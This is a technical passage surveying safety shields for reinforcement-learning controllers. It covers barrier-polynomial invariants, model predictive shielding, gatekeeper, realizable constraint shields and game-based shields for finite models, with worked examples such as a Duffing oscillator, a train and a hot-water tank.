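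The loop is sound in this sense, but it may never end. If the system has no safe action from some starting state, the loop keeps halving the box around that state forever. The same happens if safe actions exist but no linear rule with a low-degree polynomial captures them. The tool might also keep adding branches for smaller and smaller leftover pieces. The engineer then has to guess whether the problem lies in the requirement, the model or the template.

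### Two programs for one oscillator

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the loop with a Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a mass on a spring that becomes stiffer the further it stretches. With position x, velocity y and control action a, it follows

ẋ = y,  ẏ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a.

The starting states have x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. A state is unsafe if x or y is outside the range from −5 to 5.

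The loop first finds the program g₁ = 0.39x − 1.41y, with the barrier polynomial

E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680.

This invariant misses many starting states on the right, such as (2.249, 2). The loop therefore continues and finds g₂ = 0.88x − 2.34y, with

E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619.

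The second invariant misses some starting states on the left, but the first one contains them. At four sample states, the polynomials take these values:

| State (x, y) | E₁ | E₂ | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2.5, 2) | −62 | 105 | g₁ |
| (0, 0) | −680 | −619 | g₁ |
| (2.249, 2) | 1,129 | −164 | g₂ |
| (3, 3) | 4,147 | 692 | none |

The last state is neither a starting state nor an unsafe one. It lies outside both invariants, so the proof does not cover it and the synthesized program aborts there.

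The monitor uses the same polynomials to check the network's proposed actions. In one example, the starting state is (2.5, 2), where E₂ = −6.6, and the time step is 0.01 s. If the network proposes a = 0, the model predicts the next state (2.52, 1.807), where E₂ is about −22. This state is still in the second invariant, so the monitor accepts the action. If the network proposes a = 20, the predicted state is (2.52, 2.007), where E₂ is about 9 and E₁ is far above zero, so the monitor rejects the action and uses g₂ instead, which gives a = −2.48.

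It is tempting to conclude that neither program is safe alone, but this is true only of the two proofs. Under g₂ the equation of motion becomes ẏ = −2.94y − 0.12x − x³. Consider the energy

V = x⁴/4 + 0.06x² + y²/2.

V's rate of change is −2.94y², so V never increases. It is at most 12.14 over the starting states and at least 12.5 wherever |x| or |y| reaches 5. So in continuous time, g₂ is safe from every starting state, and the first program is unnecessary.

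V has degree 4, so it is in the family of polynomials the tool searches, but it fails the third condition under the Euler steps the tool uses as its model. If the mass is at rest at x = 2.5, one Euler step leaves x unchanged and gives y = −0.159, which raises V by about 0.013. This harmless modeling error therefore rules out a valid proof. In the pendulum program, two of the three branches apply almost the same rule, −17.28η − 10.09ω and −17.34η − 10.74ω, which suggests that this split also has more to do with the proof than with control.

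The oscillator also shows why rounding matters. At the starting state (−2.5, −2), E₁ is −1.2 and E₂ is about 213, so only the first invariant covers this corner, and by a small margin. Changing the coefficient of x⁴ in E₁ from 20.9 to 20.95 would make E₁ positive there, and neither invariant would cover the corner. Optimization software computes with rounded numbers and tends to return solutions at the edge of what the conditions allow, so its output may violate them slightly. *Exact safety verification of hybrid systems using sums-of-squares representation* corrects this by refining the numerical solution and then replacing its coefficients with fractions that satisfy the conditions exactly.

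### Results on fifteen systems

Zhu and colleagues tested the tool on 15 simulated control systems with between 2 and 18 state variables. They ran each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. The tool found a verified program for every system, taking between 41 seconds and 20 minutes for each. Eleven of the programs needed only one branch, and the longest had four.

In seven systems, among them a satellite and a cooling system for server racks, the network never violated the requirement and the shield never intervened. The other eight say more about the shield:

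| System | Variables | Violations by the network alone | Interventions | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 236 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 375.3 | 643.5 |
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
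| 8-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shield prevented all violations. The pendulum result is the most favourable. Its requirement was strict, since the pendulum started up to 20° from upright and counted as unsafe beyond 23°. The network alone broke this limit 60 times, and the shield prevented this with 65 interventions, about one in every 77,000 steps.

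In the 8-car platoon, the shield intervened 27 times for each violation by the network alone. Zhu and colleagues found that the network often proposed another unsafe action right after a correction, so the program had to act several times before the cars reached states the network could handle. Every state in which the shield intervened was unsafe for the network.

Shielding added the most computing time for the 18-variable oscillator (a different system from the Duffing example). The shielded network took 21.31% longer than the network alone, compared with 2% to 10% for the other systems, because the network often brought the oscillator close to the unsafe region and the shield intervened in almost 2% of all steps. A quarter of those interventions were unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the scoring rule: the simulations contained so many unsafe states that the penalty outweighed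 the reward for imitation, and the program became less like the network.

The last two columns give the average number of steps the system takes to reach a steady state. The shielded network was faster in all 15 systems. On the cartpole it took 681 steps, while the program alone took 1,913, and in the self-driving task the program was 3.5 times slower. Fallback programs of this kind are safe but slow, so the network is worth keeping for its speed even when a verified program exists.

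Zhu and colleagues do not, however, report how long the networks take to settle without a shield, so the figures show how much the network improves on the program but not how much performance it loses to the shield. The loss can hardly matter for the pendulum, where the shield intervened 65 times in five million steps, but it could be considerable for the 18-variable oscillator.

### Choosing the degree of the invariant

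The main setting for the engineer to choose is the degree of E. A higher degree allows more complicated shapes, so the invariant can fit more closely around the states that are actually safe, and the monitor rejects fewer actions. But the number of coefficients rises steeply. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n + d)!/(n! d!) coefficients. For the two-variable pendulum, that is 15 at degree 4 and 45 at degree 8. For the 8-car platoon, which has 16 variables, it is 153 at degree 2, 4,845 at degree 4 and 735,471 at degree 8.

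Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on three systems:

| System | Degree | Verification time (s) | Interventions | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 22.6 | 40,542 | 7.82% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 23.6 | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving | 4 | 24 | 128,851 | 6.97% |
| Self-driving | 8 | 25.1 | 123,671 | 26.85% |
| 8-car platoon | 2 | 172.9 | 43,952 | 8.36% |
| 8-car platoon | 4 | 540.2 | 37,990 | 9.19% |

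The search failed within its two-hour limit for the platoon at degree 8, as it did for the other two systems at degree 2.

For the pendulum, degree 8 is clearly worthwhile because it removes 24% of the interventions with almost no added computation. In the self-driving task, it removes only 4%, and the extra computing time almost quadruples because the monitor evaluates a much longer polynomial at every step. Going from degree 2 to degree 4 in the platoon removes 14% of the interventions but triples the verification time. These modest gains suggest starting with the lowest degree that works and raising it only if the shield intervenes too often.

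The intervention counts in this comparison are far higher than those in the main experiment. The pendulum has 40,542 interventions at degree 4, but only 65 in the main experiment, which also used degree 4. The self-driving car has 128,851 instead of 236, and the platoon 37,990 instead of 1,080. The degree cannot be the cause, and neither can the number of branches, since the main experiment already used a single branch for the car and the platoon. A different network, safety limit or number of runs could explain the gap, but Zhu and colleagues neither describe the comparison's set-up nor comment on the discrepancy. Readers can therefore compare these counts across degrees, but not with those of the main experiment, and the pendulum's 65 interventions may not be typical of the method.

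### A new shield for a changed environment

A network that trained in one environment may have to work in a slightly different one. Training it again takes time, and the network may not be open to changes at all. Zhu and colleagues tested a cheaper option, which is to keep the network and synthesize a new program and invariant for the new model. They used larger networks than before, which each took at least 1,500 seconds to train, and simulated 1,000 episodes per change:

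| Change | Violations by the network alone | Time to build the new shield (s) | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 | 8 |
| Pendulum: 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 | 8,748 |
| Pendulum: 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 | 7,060 |
| Self-driving: added obstacle | 203 | 392 | 108,320 |

In each case, building the new shield took less than half as long as training a new network, and the shield prevented all the violations. The shield is plainly the better choice for the cartpole, since the old network still works and needs only eight corrections. The choice is less clear for the self-driving car, because its network was trained without the obstacle and the program has to intervene about 108 times per episode to steer around it. The car stays safe, but Zhu and colleagues give no driving times for this experiment, and a network trained with the obstacle might well drive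 better.

As with the train on wet rails, none of this helps unless somebody notices the change and writes down the new model correctly.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof covers only the program, even when the program closely imitates the network, so safety still depends on the monitor's test at every step. Switching the monitor off would save computing time, but all 60 pendulum violations would return.

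The monitor's test depends on predicting the next state correctly. In the Duffing example, suppose the network proposes a = 13 at the state (2.5, 2). The model predicts a next state with E₂ of about −2, so the monitor accepts the action. If an unmodelled push adds 3 to the acceleration, E₂ is actually about +3, and the system leaves both invariants in a single step. The synthesized program then has no rule to apply and aborts. g₂ would still have been safe here, because the energy V is 12.4, which is below 12.5, but the tool's proof does not establish that.

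An engineer who knows such pushes occur can include them in the model as a bounded disturbance. Other tests of an action need different predictions, but testing an action before the system takes it always requires some model of what the action will do.

The other limitation is that the tool needs a trained network to imitate, so the shield does not exist while the network learns and cannot make exploration safe. The network also never learns to work with the shield, which may be one reason the platoon's network repeated its unsafe proposals after each correction. Anderson and colleagues instead start with a verified program and rebuild the shield during training.

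### When the network has more to do than stay safe

In most of the 15 systems, the network's task is to bring the system to rest in a safe place, so a program that imitates the network will tend to be safe as well. Two of the tool's four authors later examined what happens when the task is different. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) trained one pendulum network with a reward for safety alone and another with an additional reward for keeping the pendulum moving. They then derived 50 linear programs from each network and tried to verify them with the 2019 tool. Thirty-five of the programs from the first network passed, and none from the second did.

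This is a serious weakness, because most useful tasks involve more than staying safe. A linear program that copies a restless network picks up some of its restlessness, which a fallback should not have. The safety penalty in the scoring rule discourages this, but it was not strong enough in this experiment.

Xiong and Jagannathan drop the imitation and generate linear controllers with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method that minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. The 2019 work had rejected such controllers because they ignore unsafe states and regularly violated the safety requirements. The newer method generates ten controllers at a time with randomly varied weights, then searches for a schedule that switches between them, for example every 100 steps, so that no state the system can reach is unsafe. If no schedule passes, it generates ten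 more. This shield doesn't need a trained network, so it can be in place before training begins.

The new method also scales better on the systems that Xiong and Jagannathan tried. It verified a stack of 32 helicopter models with 896 state variables in about 50 minutes on average. The 2019 tool found no verified controller within an hour for 13 of the 20 systems compared. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because all 20 systems were linear. Reachable states are easy to compute for linear systems, whereas barrier polynomials are designed for polynomial systems like the Duffing oscillator. The new method's guarantee is also weaker by default. It covers 500 or 1,000 steps and extends to unlimited time only if the set of reachable states at some step fits inside the set from an earlier step.

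Imitation is therefore useful but not essential. It makes most sense when a trained network already exists, its task is mainly to stabilize the system, and the physics is polynomial with few variables. The monitor does not require the program to resemble the network, since it checks only whether the next state lies in the invariant. But Zhu and colleagues expect that a program that acts like the network would have an invariant containing most of the states the network visits, and would therefore interrupt it less often. They did not build a second shield without imitation for the same network to test this, so how much the resemblance helps is unknown.

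## Deciding at each step whether the network may act

The rule described so far accepts a network's action if every next state allowed by the worst-case model lies in a precomputed invariant φ. A monitor can instead simulate the fallback program before each action, or use a solver to find an action that meets a list of constraints. The three methods differ in the models they need, the actions they accept and the computing time they take.

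### Looking up the next state in an invariant

Once φ exists as a polynomial, the monitor only has to predict one step and evaluate φ, which added 2% to 10% to the computing time in most of Zhu and colleagues' systems. The same test works in finite models, where an algorithm can find the largest possible φ by solving a game. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, give a version in which the safe set can change between time steps, for example because an obstacle moves in a known way. They also warn that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe set and never finish its task.

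Most of the work is in computing φ beforehand, and it grows steeply when a robot has to operate in unfamiliar places. Bastani (2019) points out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* that an invariant covering every possible arrangement of obstacles must include the obstacles in the state. Suppose a car's motion has four variables and the state also records two coordinates for each of ten obstacles. A degree-4 polynomial in all 24 variables has 20,475 coefficients, compared with 70 for the motion variables alone. A grid over the state space grows even faster. With 100 points per variable, it needs 10⁴⁸ points instead of 10⁸.

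### Simulating the fallback program

Bastani's alternative, model predictive shielding, checks only the state that the network's action would lead to. It needs a deterministic model P(s, a), which gives a single next state, and a small invariant φ₀ around safe equilibrium points. These are states in which the robot can remain at rest, such as a parked car or a hovering quadcopter. A state is recoverable if the fallback program g reaches φ₀ from it within N − 1 steps without passing through an unsafe state. The monitor tests an action f(s) as follows:

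1. Predict the next state s′ = P(s, f(s)).
2. If s′ lies in φ₀, accept the action. If s′ is unsafe, reject it.
3. Otherwise, replace s′ with P(s′, g(s′)) and return to step 2. If N states have produced no answer, reject the action.

For example, the train may be travelling at 20 m/s with 120 m left. Each step lasts one second, and φ₀ is a standstill before the stopping point. If the train accelerates for one step, it will be travelling at 21 m/s with 99.5 m left. The monitor simulates braking from there and rejects the action because the train would cover 104 m in eight seconds and pass the stopping point.

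The monitor also rejects an action if the simulated train has not stopped by the end of the simulation, so a short horizon reduces performance but not safety. With N = 5, the simulation covers four seconds of braking, so the monitor keeps the train at or below 8 m/s, even with kilometres of free track ahead.

### Why recoverable states stay recoverable

The safety proof assumes that every starting state lies in φ₀ and is therefore recoverable. It then shows that each step from a recoverable state s leads to another recoverable state. If the monitor accepts the network's action, the simulation has shown that the next state is recoverable. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback program acts. When s is outside φ₀, the program would reach φ₀ from s after some number t of steps, so the next state is recoverable because the program needs only t − 1 steps from there. When s is in φ₀, the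 next state is too, because φ₀ is invariant. The system therefore visits only recoverable states, all of which are safe.

The recoverable states thus also form an inductive invariant. Model predictive shielding applies the original test with this set as φ, but doesn't require computing the set or finding a formula for it. The engineer proves only φ₀ in advance, and the monitor extends it one state at a time, simulating at most N steps per check. If time runs out, the monitor can safely reject the action because the current state is already known to be recoverable.

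The extension can be useful even when a larger invariant exists. In the Duffing example, the monitor rejected the action a = 20 because it led to (2.52, 2.007), where the polynomial E₂ is about 9. One simulated step of the program g₂ from that state leads to (2.54, 1.785), where E₂ is about −10. With the second invariant as φ₀, the state is recoverable, so the monitor would accept the action.

Bastani's fallback program combines an equilibrium policy, which keeps the robot near rest, with a recovery policy, which steers it there. Only the equilibrium policy needs a proof. The recovery policy can be another neural network, because the monitor simulates each recovery before relying on it. Bastani trains the recovery policy from states that the main network visits after a random number of steps and rewards it for reaching φ₀. A poor recovery policy makes fewer states recoverable, so the shield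 becomes more conservative but remains safe.

The method still assumes that the robot knows where the obstacles are when it acts. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that model predictive shielding and its extensions all need a representation of the safe states.

### The cart-pole experiment

Bastani tested the method on a cart that balances a pole. The network had to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians, or 8.6°, of upright.

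A balanced pole is an unstable equilibrium, so φ₀ must contain more than the exact upright position. Bastani stabilizes the pole with a linear-quadratic regulator and uses the regulator's cost function V to shape φ₀. A sum-of-squares search then finds a bound ε for which the states with V(s) ≤ ε form a safe invariant. The physics is the same wherever the cart stands, so this set can be shifted sideways to cover every cart position. The search approximates the physics with a degree-5 Taylor polynomial, and Bastani acknowledges that the formal guarantee does not hold with such approximations.

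Bastani trained the network on runs of 200 steps and then compared three controllers over 100 random runs. All three were safe throughout, including the network without a shield. The unshielded network travelled farthest, followed by the shielded network. The third controller, whose shield had no recovery policy, travelled the shortest distance because it could never leave φ₀.

When Bastani lengthened the runs to 1,000 steps without retraining, the shielded network stayed safe, while the unshielded one travelled well but had a safety probability of essentially zero. The paper defines this probability as the share of visited states that are safe. That is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, because if the first 200 of 1,000 steps are safe, the share is at least 20%. The figure makes more sense as the share of whole runs without a violation. Under either definition, a network that had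 passed every test became dangerous because it ran for longer. The experiment covers only one simple system, so it gives little idea of how much the shield reduces performance elsewhere.

### Random disturbances

Simulating one future is enough only if the system then behaves as simulated. Suppose a train's brakes can slow it at any rate between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². After one second of braking, its position is uncertain by 0.5 m, and after five seconds by 12.5 m. A test that looks one step ahead has to account for only the first of these uncertainties, while model predictive shielding has to account for the uncertainty that builds up over the whole recovery.

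*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extended the method to systems with random disturbances whose distribution is known. Its fallback controller plans a path to an equilibrium point as if there were no disturbances, then corrects for them while following the path. To test a state, the monitor simulates this recovery many times with random disturbances. At each time step, it draws a box around the simulated deviations from the path, and the boxes together form a tube. The monitor treats the state as recoverable if the tube contains no unsafe state and ends inside an invariant around the equilibrium point.

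The number of simulated runs, M, determines how far one can trust the boxes. Li and Bastani require

M ≥ (n log(2eM/n) + log(4/δ)) / ε²,

where n is the number of state variables. With probability at least 1 − δ over the simulated runs, the box for a given time step then contains the true deviation with probability at least 1 − ε. A recovery of T steps uses T + 1 boxes, so the total risk of leaving the tube is at most (T + 1)ε.

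Li and Bastani's main theorem covers one step of the shielded policy. If the fallback can recover from the current state with probability at least 1 − (T + 1)ε, the same is true of the next state, except with probability at most 2(T + 1)δ due to unlucky samples. The theorem doesn't guarantee safety for a whole run. They explain that no such guarantee is possible under their assumptions, because a large disturbance can arrive at any step.

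The bound is also very loose. The experiments used 1,500 simulated runs and systems with four state variables. With δ = 0.01, the formula gives ε ≈ 0.16, so for recoveries of six or more steps the total risk bound exceeds 1 and provides no guarantee. Reaching ε = 0.001 would take about 80 million runs per check.

The formula is part of the problem. It uses n as the VC dimension of boxes, a measure of how flexible a family of shapes is, but the correct value is 2n, so the bound is slightly too optimistic. But a direct textbook argument for the smallest box around the samples needs only (2n/ε) log(2n/δ) runs. With this second formula, 1,500 runs give ε ≈ 0.036, and about 53,000 are enough for ε = 0.001. That is still a lot of simulation before every action, particularly since the fallback controller solves an optimization problem at each simulated step.

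Li and Bastani therefore took two shortcuts. They computed the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and reused them everywhere. They also estimated the invariant around the equilibrium point from samples rather than proving it. They acknowledge that both shortcuts break the guarantee and that the method was still too slow for production systems.

Their results are good, though they are empirical evidence rather than an application of the theorem. They tested a cart-pole and two kinds of particle that had to reach a goal among obstacles, with 50 scenarios and three random seeds for each system. The learned policy alone was often unsafe, and the deterministic version of the shield was only slightly safer. The robust version had no violations, but it lowered the probability of reaching the goal by about 20% in the hardest task, a particle that steers like a car. If each system had 150 independent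 runs with no violations, we can be 95% confident that its risk per run is below about 2%.

To guarantee safety over a whole run, a method must limit the total risk across all steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* sets a tolerance εₜ for each step t and adds the tolerances to bound that total. For example, if the total risk over 1,000 steps may be at most 1% and the tolerances are equal, each check may have at most a 0.001% chance of being wrong. Verifying such a small probability by sampling is hardly practical in real time, so the method calculates the uncertainty analytically from a learned model. *RECREG* (2026) offers several versions of its check, from an exact calculation with a known probabilistic model to an estimate from experience without a model.

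### Switching to the fallback later

Model predictive shielding checks whether the fallback program could take over after one more step. This check can be too strict. For example, a robot might be moving along a narrow corridor with a side pocket where it can hide from a moving obstacle that fills the corridor's whole width. Once the robot is some way from the pocket, it may be too late to go back, but it may still be able to reach its goal before the obstacle arrives.

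A method called gatekeeper handles such cases by testing many switching times. For each one, it simulates the network up to that time and the fallback program afterward, looking for the latest switching time from which the fallback still succeeds. If any switching time later than zero works, the network may act. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) prove that gatekeeper accepts the nominal controller, here the network, in every state where model predictive shielding does. This follows because one control interval is among the switching times that gatekeeper tries.

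They compared the methods in simulation, with five trials per task. In both tasks, a conventional controller took the place of the neural network:

| Task | Method | Steps left to the nominal controller | Reached the goal | Time per check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.31 |
| Corridor | gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.86 |
| Corridor | gatekeeper, parallel | 87.5% | yes | 1.30 |
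| Motorway | model predictive shielding | 67.5% | yes | 2.64 |
| Motorway | gatekeeper | 100% | yes | 3.63 |
| Motorway | gatekeeper, parallel | 100% | yes | 2.97 |

In the corridor, model predictive shielding sent the robot back to the pocket every time the obstacle came near, and the robot never reached the goal. On the motorway, the car's own lane was clear, but the fallback was to change to another lane with a moving vehicle in between. Model predictive shielding changed lanes needlessly whenever a later change looked unsafe. Testing all switching times in parallel removes gatekeeper's extra computing time in the corridor and about two thirds of it on the motorway.

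Gatekeeper's extra freedom depends on predicting the controller's future actions. Halfway down the corridor, the fallback may no longer work, and the robot is safe only if the controller keeps acting as the simulation predicted. A network in training adds random noise to its actions and changes its weights, so it may not act as predicted. Model predictive shielding is safer during training because the fallback is available after every accepted step. Gatekeeper suits a fixed network whose actions the monitor can reproduce exactly.

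### When no safe action exists

Some shields have no separate fallback program. When the network's action breaks a constraint, they replace it with the closest action that satisfies every constraint. This can change the action less than switching to a different controller would, but the system may reach a state where no action satisfies every constraint.

Suppose the train's shield has a single constraint, that the next state must not lie past the stopping point. At 14 m/s with 10 m left, the train covers 13 m in the next second even if it brakes, so every available action breaks the constraint. The engineer can program the shield to stop the motors or let the network's action through in this case, but neither option is safe. The mistake happened several seconds earlier, when the constraint allowed the train to go too fast to stop in time.

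A shield is realizable if a safe action exists in every state that it allows. A shield with a verified fallback program is always realizable, because the third condition on φ requires the program's own action to always be safe. For the same purpose, Feng and colleagues require at least one action to be available in every state of the invariant. A shield made only of constraints needs a separate proof of realizability.

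*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) provides such a proof for continuous states and actions. Before deployment, the method checks whether every state has an action that meets all the requirements. During operation, the shield replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one.

Their method also covers requirements that depend on the past, such as a rule against driving in loops. Realizability easily fails when rules are combined. For example, a robot at the end of a blind alley can avoid the walls only by going back the way it came, which the loop rule forbids. The offline check must therefore consider the robot's stored history as well as its present state.

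Kim, Corsi and colleagues applied the shield to robot navigation and to a task with several moving particles, and report that it ensured safety without lowering the network's success rate. Testing a shield cannot replace the offline check, because an unrealizable shield could pass 500 tests and the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would still be about 0.6%.

If a gust pushes a robot into a state that the model excludes, even a realizable constraint-based shield may find no solution. Model predictive shielding still has a program to run, although there is no guarantee that the program will work.

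### Running the shield only where it is needed

A network may be safe in most of the states it visits, so checking every action can waste time. Verification-guided shielding identifies those states in advance. After training, a verification tool divides the state space into regions and tries to prove that the network acts safely throughout each one. The method merges the regions where the proof fails into a compact description and runs the shield only when the current state lies in one of them.

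This is much easier than proving the whole network safe, because the shield can stay on in any region where the verifier runs out of time. To turn the shield off in a region, the verifier must prove that every action the network could take there leads to a state the shield could handle, not just one that isn't yet unsafe. Otherwise the network could drive the train past its last braking point while the shield is off.

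The time saved depends on how often the system is in unverified regions and how long the shield takes to run. Suppose a full check takes 1.31 ms, as model predictive shielding did in the corridor, and looking up the region takes 0.05 ms. If the shield is needed in 10% of steps, the average checking time falls to 0.18 ms, a reduction of 86%. There is little to gain if the shield is a polynomial test that adds only a few percent to the computing time. Every update to the weights also invalidates the regional proofs, so the method suits a network that has finished training.

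Gatekeeper can also reduce the number of checks, since an accepted plan stays valid as long as the predictions hold. In the motorway task, each search certified 6 s of driving on average and the monitor updated every 0.05 s, so one search could in principle cover 120 updates. Another vehicle may behave unexpectedly in that time, so a real monitor would need to search again whenever its predictions fail.

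### Choosing a monitor

For a small system with known physics and a fixed environment, the precomputed invariant is usually the best choice because it gives the strongest guarantee with the least computation per step. Model predictive shielding suits cases where the environment varies or no large invariant can be found, provided the model stays accurate for as long as a recovery takes.

| Method | Model required | Horizon of the guarantee | Work per step | Typical failure |
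|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed invariant | worst-case model of one step | unlimited | one prediction, one evaluation of φ | no usable φ found for many variables |
| Model predictive shielding | deterministic model of the whole recovery | unlimited | up to N simulated steps | prediction errors build up |
| Robust version | model with known random disturbances | one recovery at a time | many simulated recoveries | too few samples for a meaningful bound |
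| Gatekeeper | as for model predictive shielding, plus the network's future actions | unlimited if predictions hold | several simulations | network departs from the predicted actions |
| Realizable constraints | constraints on states, actions and history | unlimited within the model | search for the closest safe action | no action left outside the model |
| Verification-guided shielding | the shield's model and a fixed network | same as the shield's | region lookup, sometimes a full check | proofs expire when the network changes |

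## Computing shields for finite models

When a finite number of states captures everything relevant to safety, an algorithm can find all the safe ones without anyone writing a fallback program first. A barrier polynomial or a simulated recovery usually identifies only some of them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) worked out the finite-state method for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

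### Requirements as automata

The engineer states the requirement in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with a few operators for describing sequences of events. G p means that p holds at every step, and X p means that p holds at the next step.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Users draw off between 0 and 1 litre per second, which the controller cannot influence. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and a closed valve lets in nothing. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. For closing, the last rule reads

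G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

The method handles safety requirements, meaning those whose violation always shows up after finitely many steps, such as "the tank never overflows". "The tank is full at some point" is not a safety requirement, because no finite record can prove that the tank will never fill.

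A known algorithm translates such a formula into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads events one at a time and enters an error state at the first violation. For the valve rule, the machine only has to store the current setting and how much longer it must last. The current state is then enough to check requirements about the past.

### The safety game

The second input is an abstraction, a worst-case model with finitely many states. Alshiekh and colleagues combine it with the automaton into a game between the controller and the environment. Each game state pairs a state of the abstraction with a state of the automaton. In every round, the environment chooses what the controller observes, and the controller chooses an action. The controller wins if the automaton never reaches its error state. It also wins if the environment makes a move the abstraction rules out, so the guarantee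 covers only environments consistent with the abstraction.

Könighofer and colleagues describe how to solve the game by working backward:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Mark every state in which each available action gives the environment a way to reach a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

The unmarked states form the winning region. Every state in this region has at least one action that keeps the system inside it, so the region is an inductive invariant if it contains the starting states. The shield stores all such actions for each state, and any rule that picks one of them can serve as the fallback program. The algorithm's running time grows linearly with the size of the game.

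### Solving the water tank by hand

Suppose the level is a whole number of litres, and levels below 1 or above 99 are unsafe. In one second, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre if it is closed.

The first round of marking finds the states in which the valve is not yet allowed to switch and the next second could cause a violation. These are the states with the valve locked open at 98 or 99 litres, or locked closed at 1 litre. The second round adds states that could lead to one of these a second later. If the valve must stay open for two more seconds at 96 or 97 litres, the level could reach 98 or 99 with one second of the lock left. Similarly, a valve that must stay closed for two more seconds is dangerous at 2 litres. A third round adds no states, so only nine states inside the permitted range are dangerous.

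When the valve is free to switch, the shield allows these actions:

| Valve now | Level (litres) | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| open | 1–3 | keep open |
| open | 4–97 | keep open or close |
| open | 98–99 | close |
| closed | 1 | open |
| closed | 2–93 | keep closed or open |
| closed | 94–99 | keep closed |

Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so the valve can safely open only at 93 litres or below. Three seconds of draining can remove 3 litres, so it can safely close only at 4 litres or above. Alshiekh and colleagues obtain the same limits from their game, which has 602 states.

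### Permissive for the model, conservative in the world

This shield is maximally permissive: it blocks an action only if every safe shield would have to block it. If the shield blocks an action, the environment could force a violation after that action, whatever the controller did later, using only moves that the abstraction permits. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that fits the abstraction and gives every permitted move a positive probability. In that environment, the blocked action creates a risk that no later decision can remove. Because the real environment could be this one, a shield that relies only on the abstraction must block the action to guarantee safety.

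The shield can still be conservative, because the abstraction may permit behaviour that never occurs in the real system. Suppose the engineer records the tank's level only in bands of 1–9, 10–19 and so on up to 90–99 litres. This cuts the game to about a tenth of its size. But the model no longer includes the position within a band, so in the model the water can rise one band every second that the valve is open. In three seconds, the level could rise from the sixties to the nineties, or from the seventies to an overflow. The new shield therefore allows opening the valve only below 70 litres, although opening it at 93 is safe. Similarly, it allows closing the valve only from 30 litres upward instead of 4.

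Alshiekh and colleagues used a coarse abstraction for a simulated car. The shield took as input which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, although the car moved only 3 pixels per step. Computing the shield took 2 seconds, and the car never crashed.

### Shields that accept some risk

Sometimes the winning region is empty or too small to be useful, as with the delivery drone that shares its airspace. The engineer can then replace the game with a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Let V(s) be the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. The risk of an action a is the average of V over the possible next states:

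r(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

A simple shield allows an action if r(s, a) ≤ ε for a chosen threshold ε. If even the safest action in a state has a risk above ε, the shield blocks every action there. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) instead compare each action with the safest one in the same state. Their shield allows an action if δ · r(s, a) is no larger than the lowest risk in that state. With δ = 0.5, for example, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one.

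The relative rule always leaves at least one action, but if the safest action has no risk, every positive δ blocks all risky actions. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) report in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this happened in all their test models.

Both rules assume that the probabilities are known. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt and Galesloot, 2026) instead estimates them during training.

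### Why small risks add up

It is tempting to read ε = 0.1 as a promise that at most 10% of runs end badly. An example from Könighofer and colleagues shows why this is wrong. A run has four steps, and at each step the controller chooses between action A, which is safe, and action B, which leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1. After B, the controller could choose A for the rest of the run, so the risk of B is exactly 0.1 at every step. The shield therefore always allows B. A network that takes B four times fails with probability

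1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

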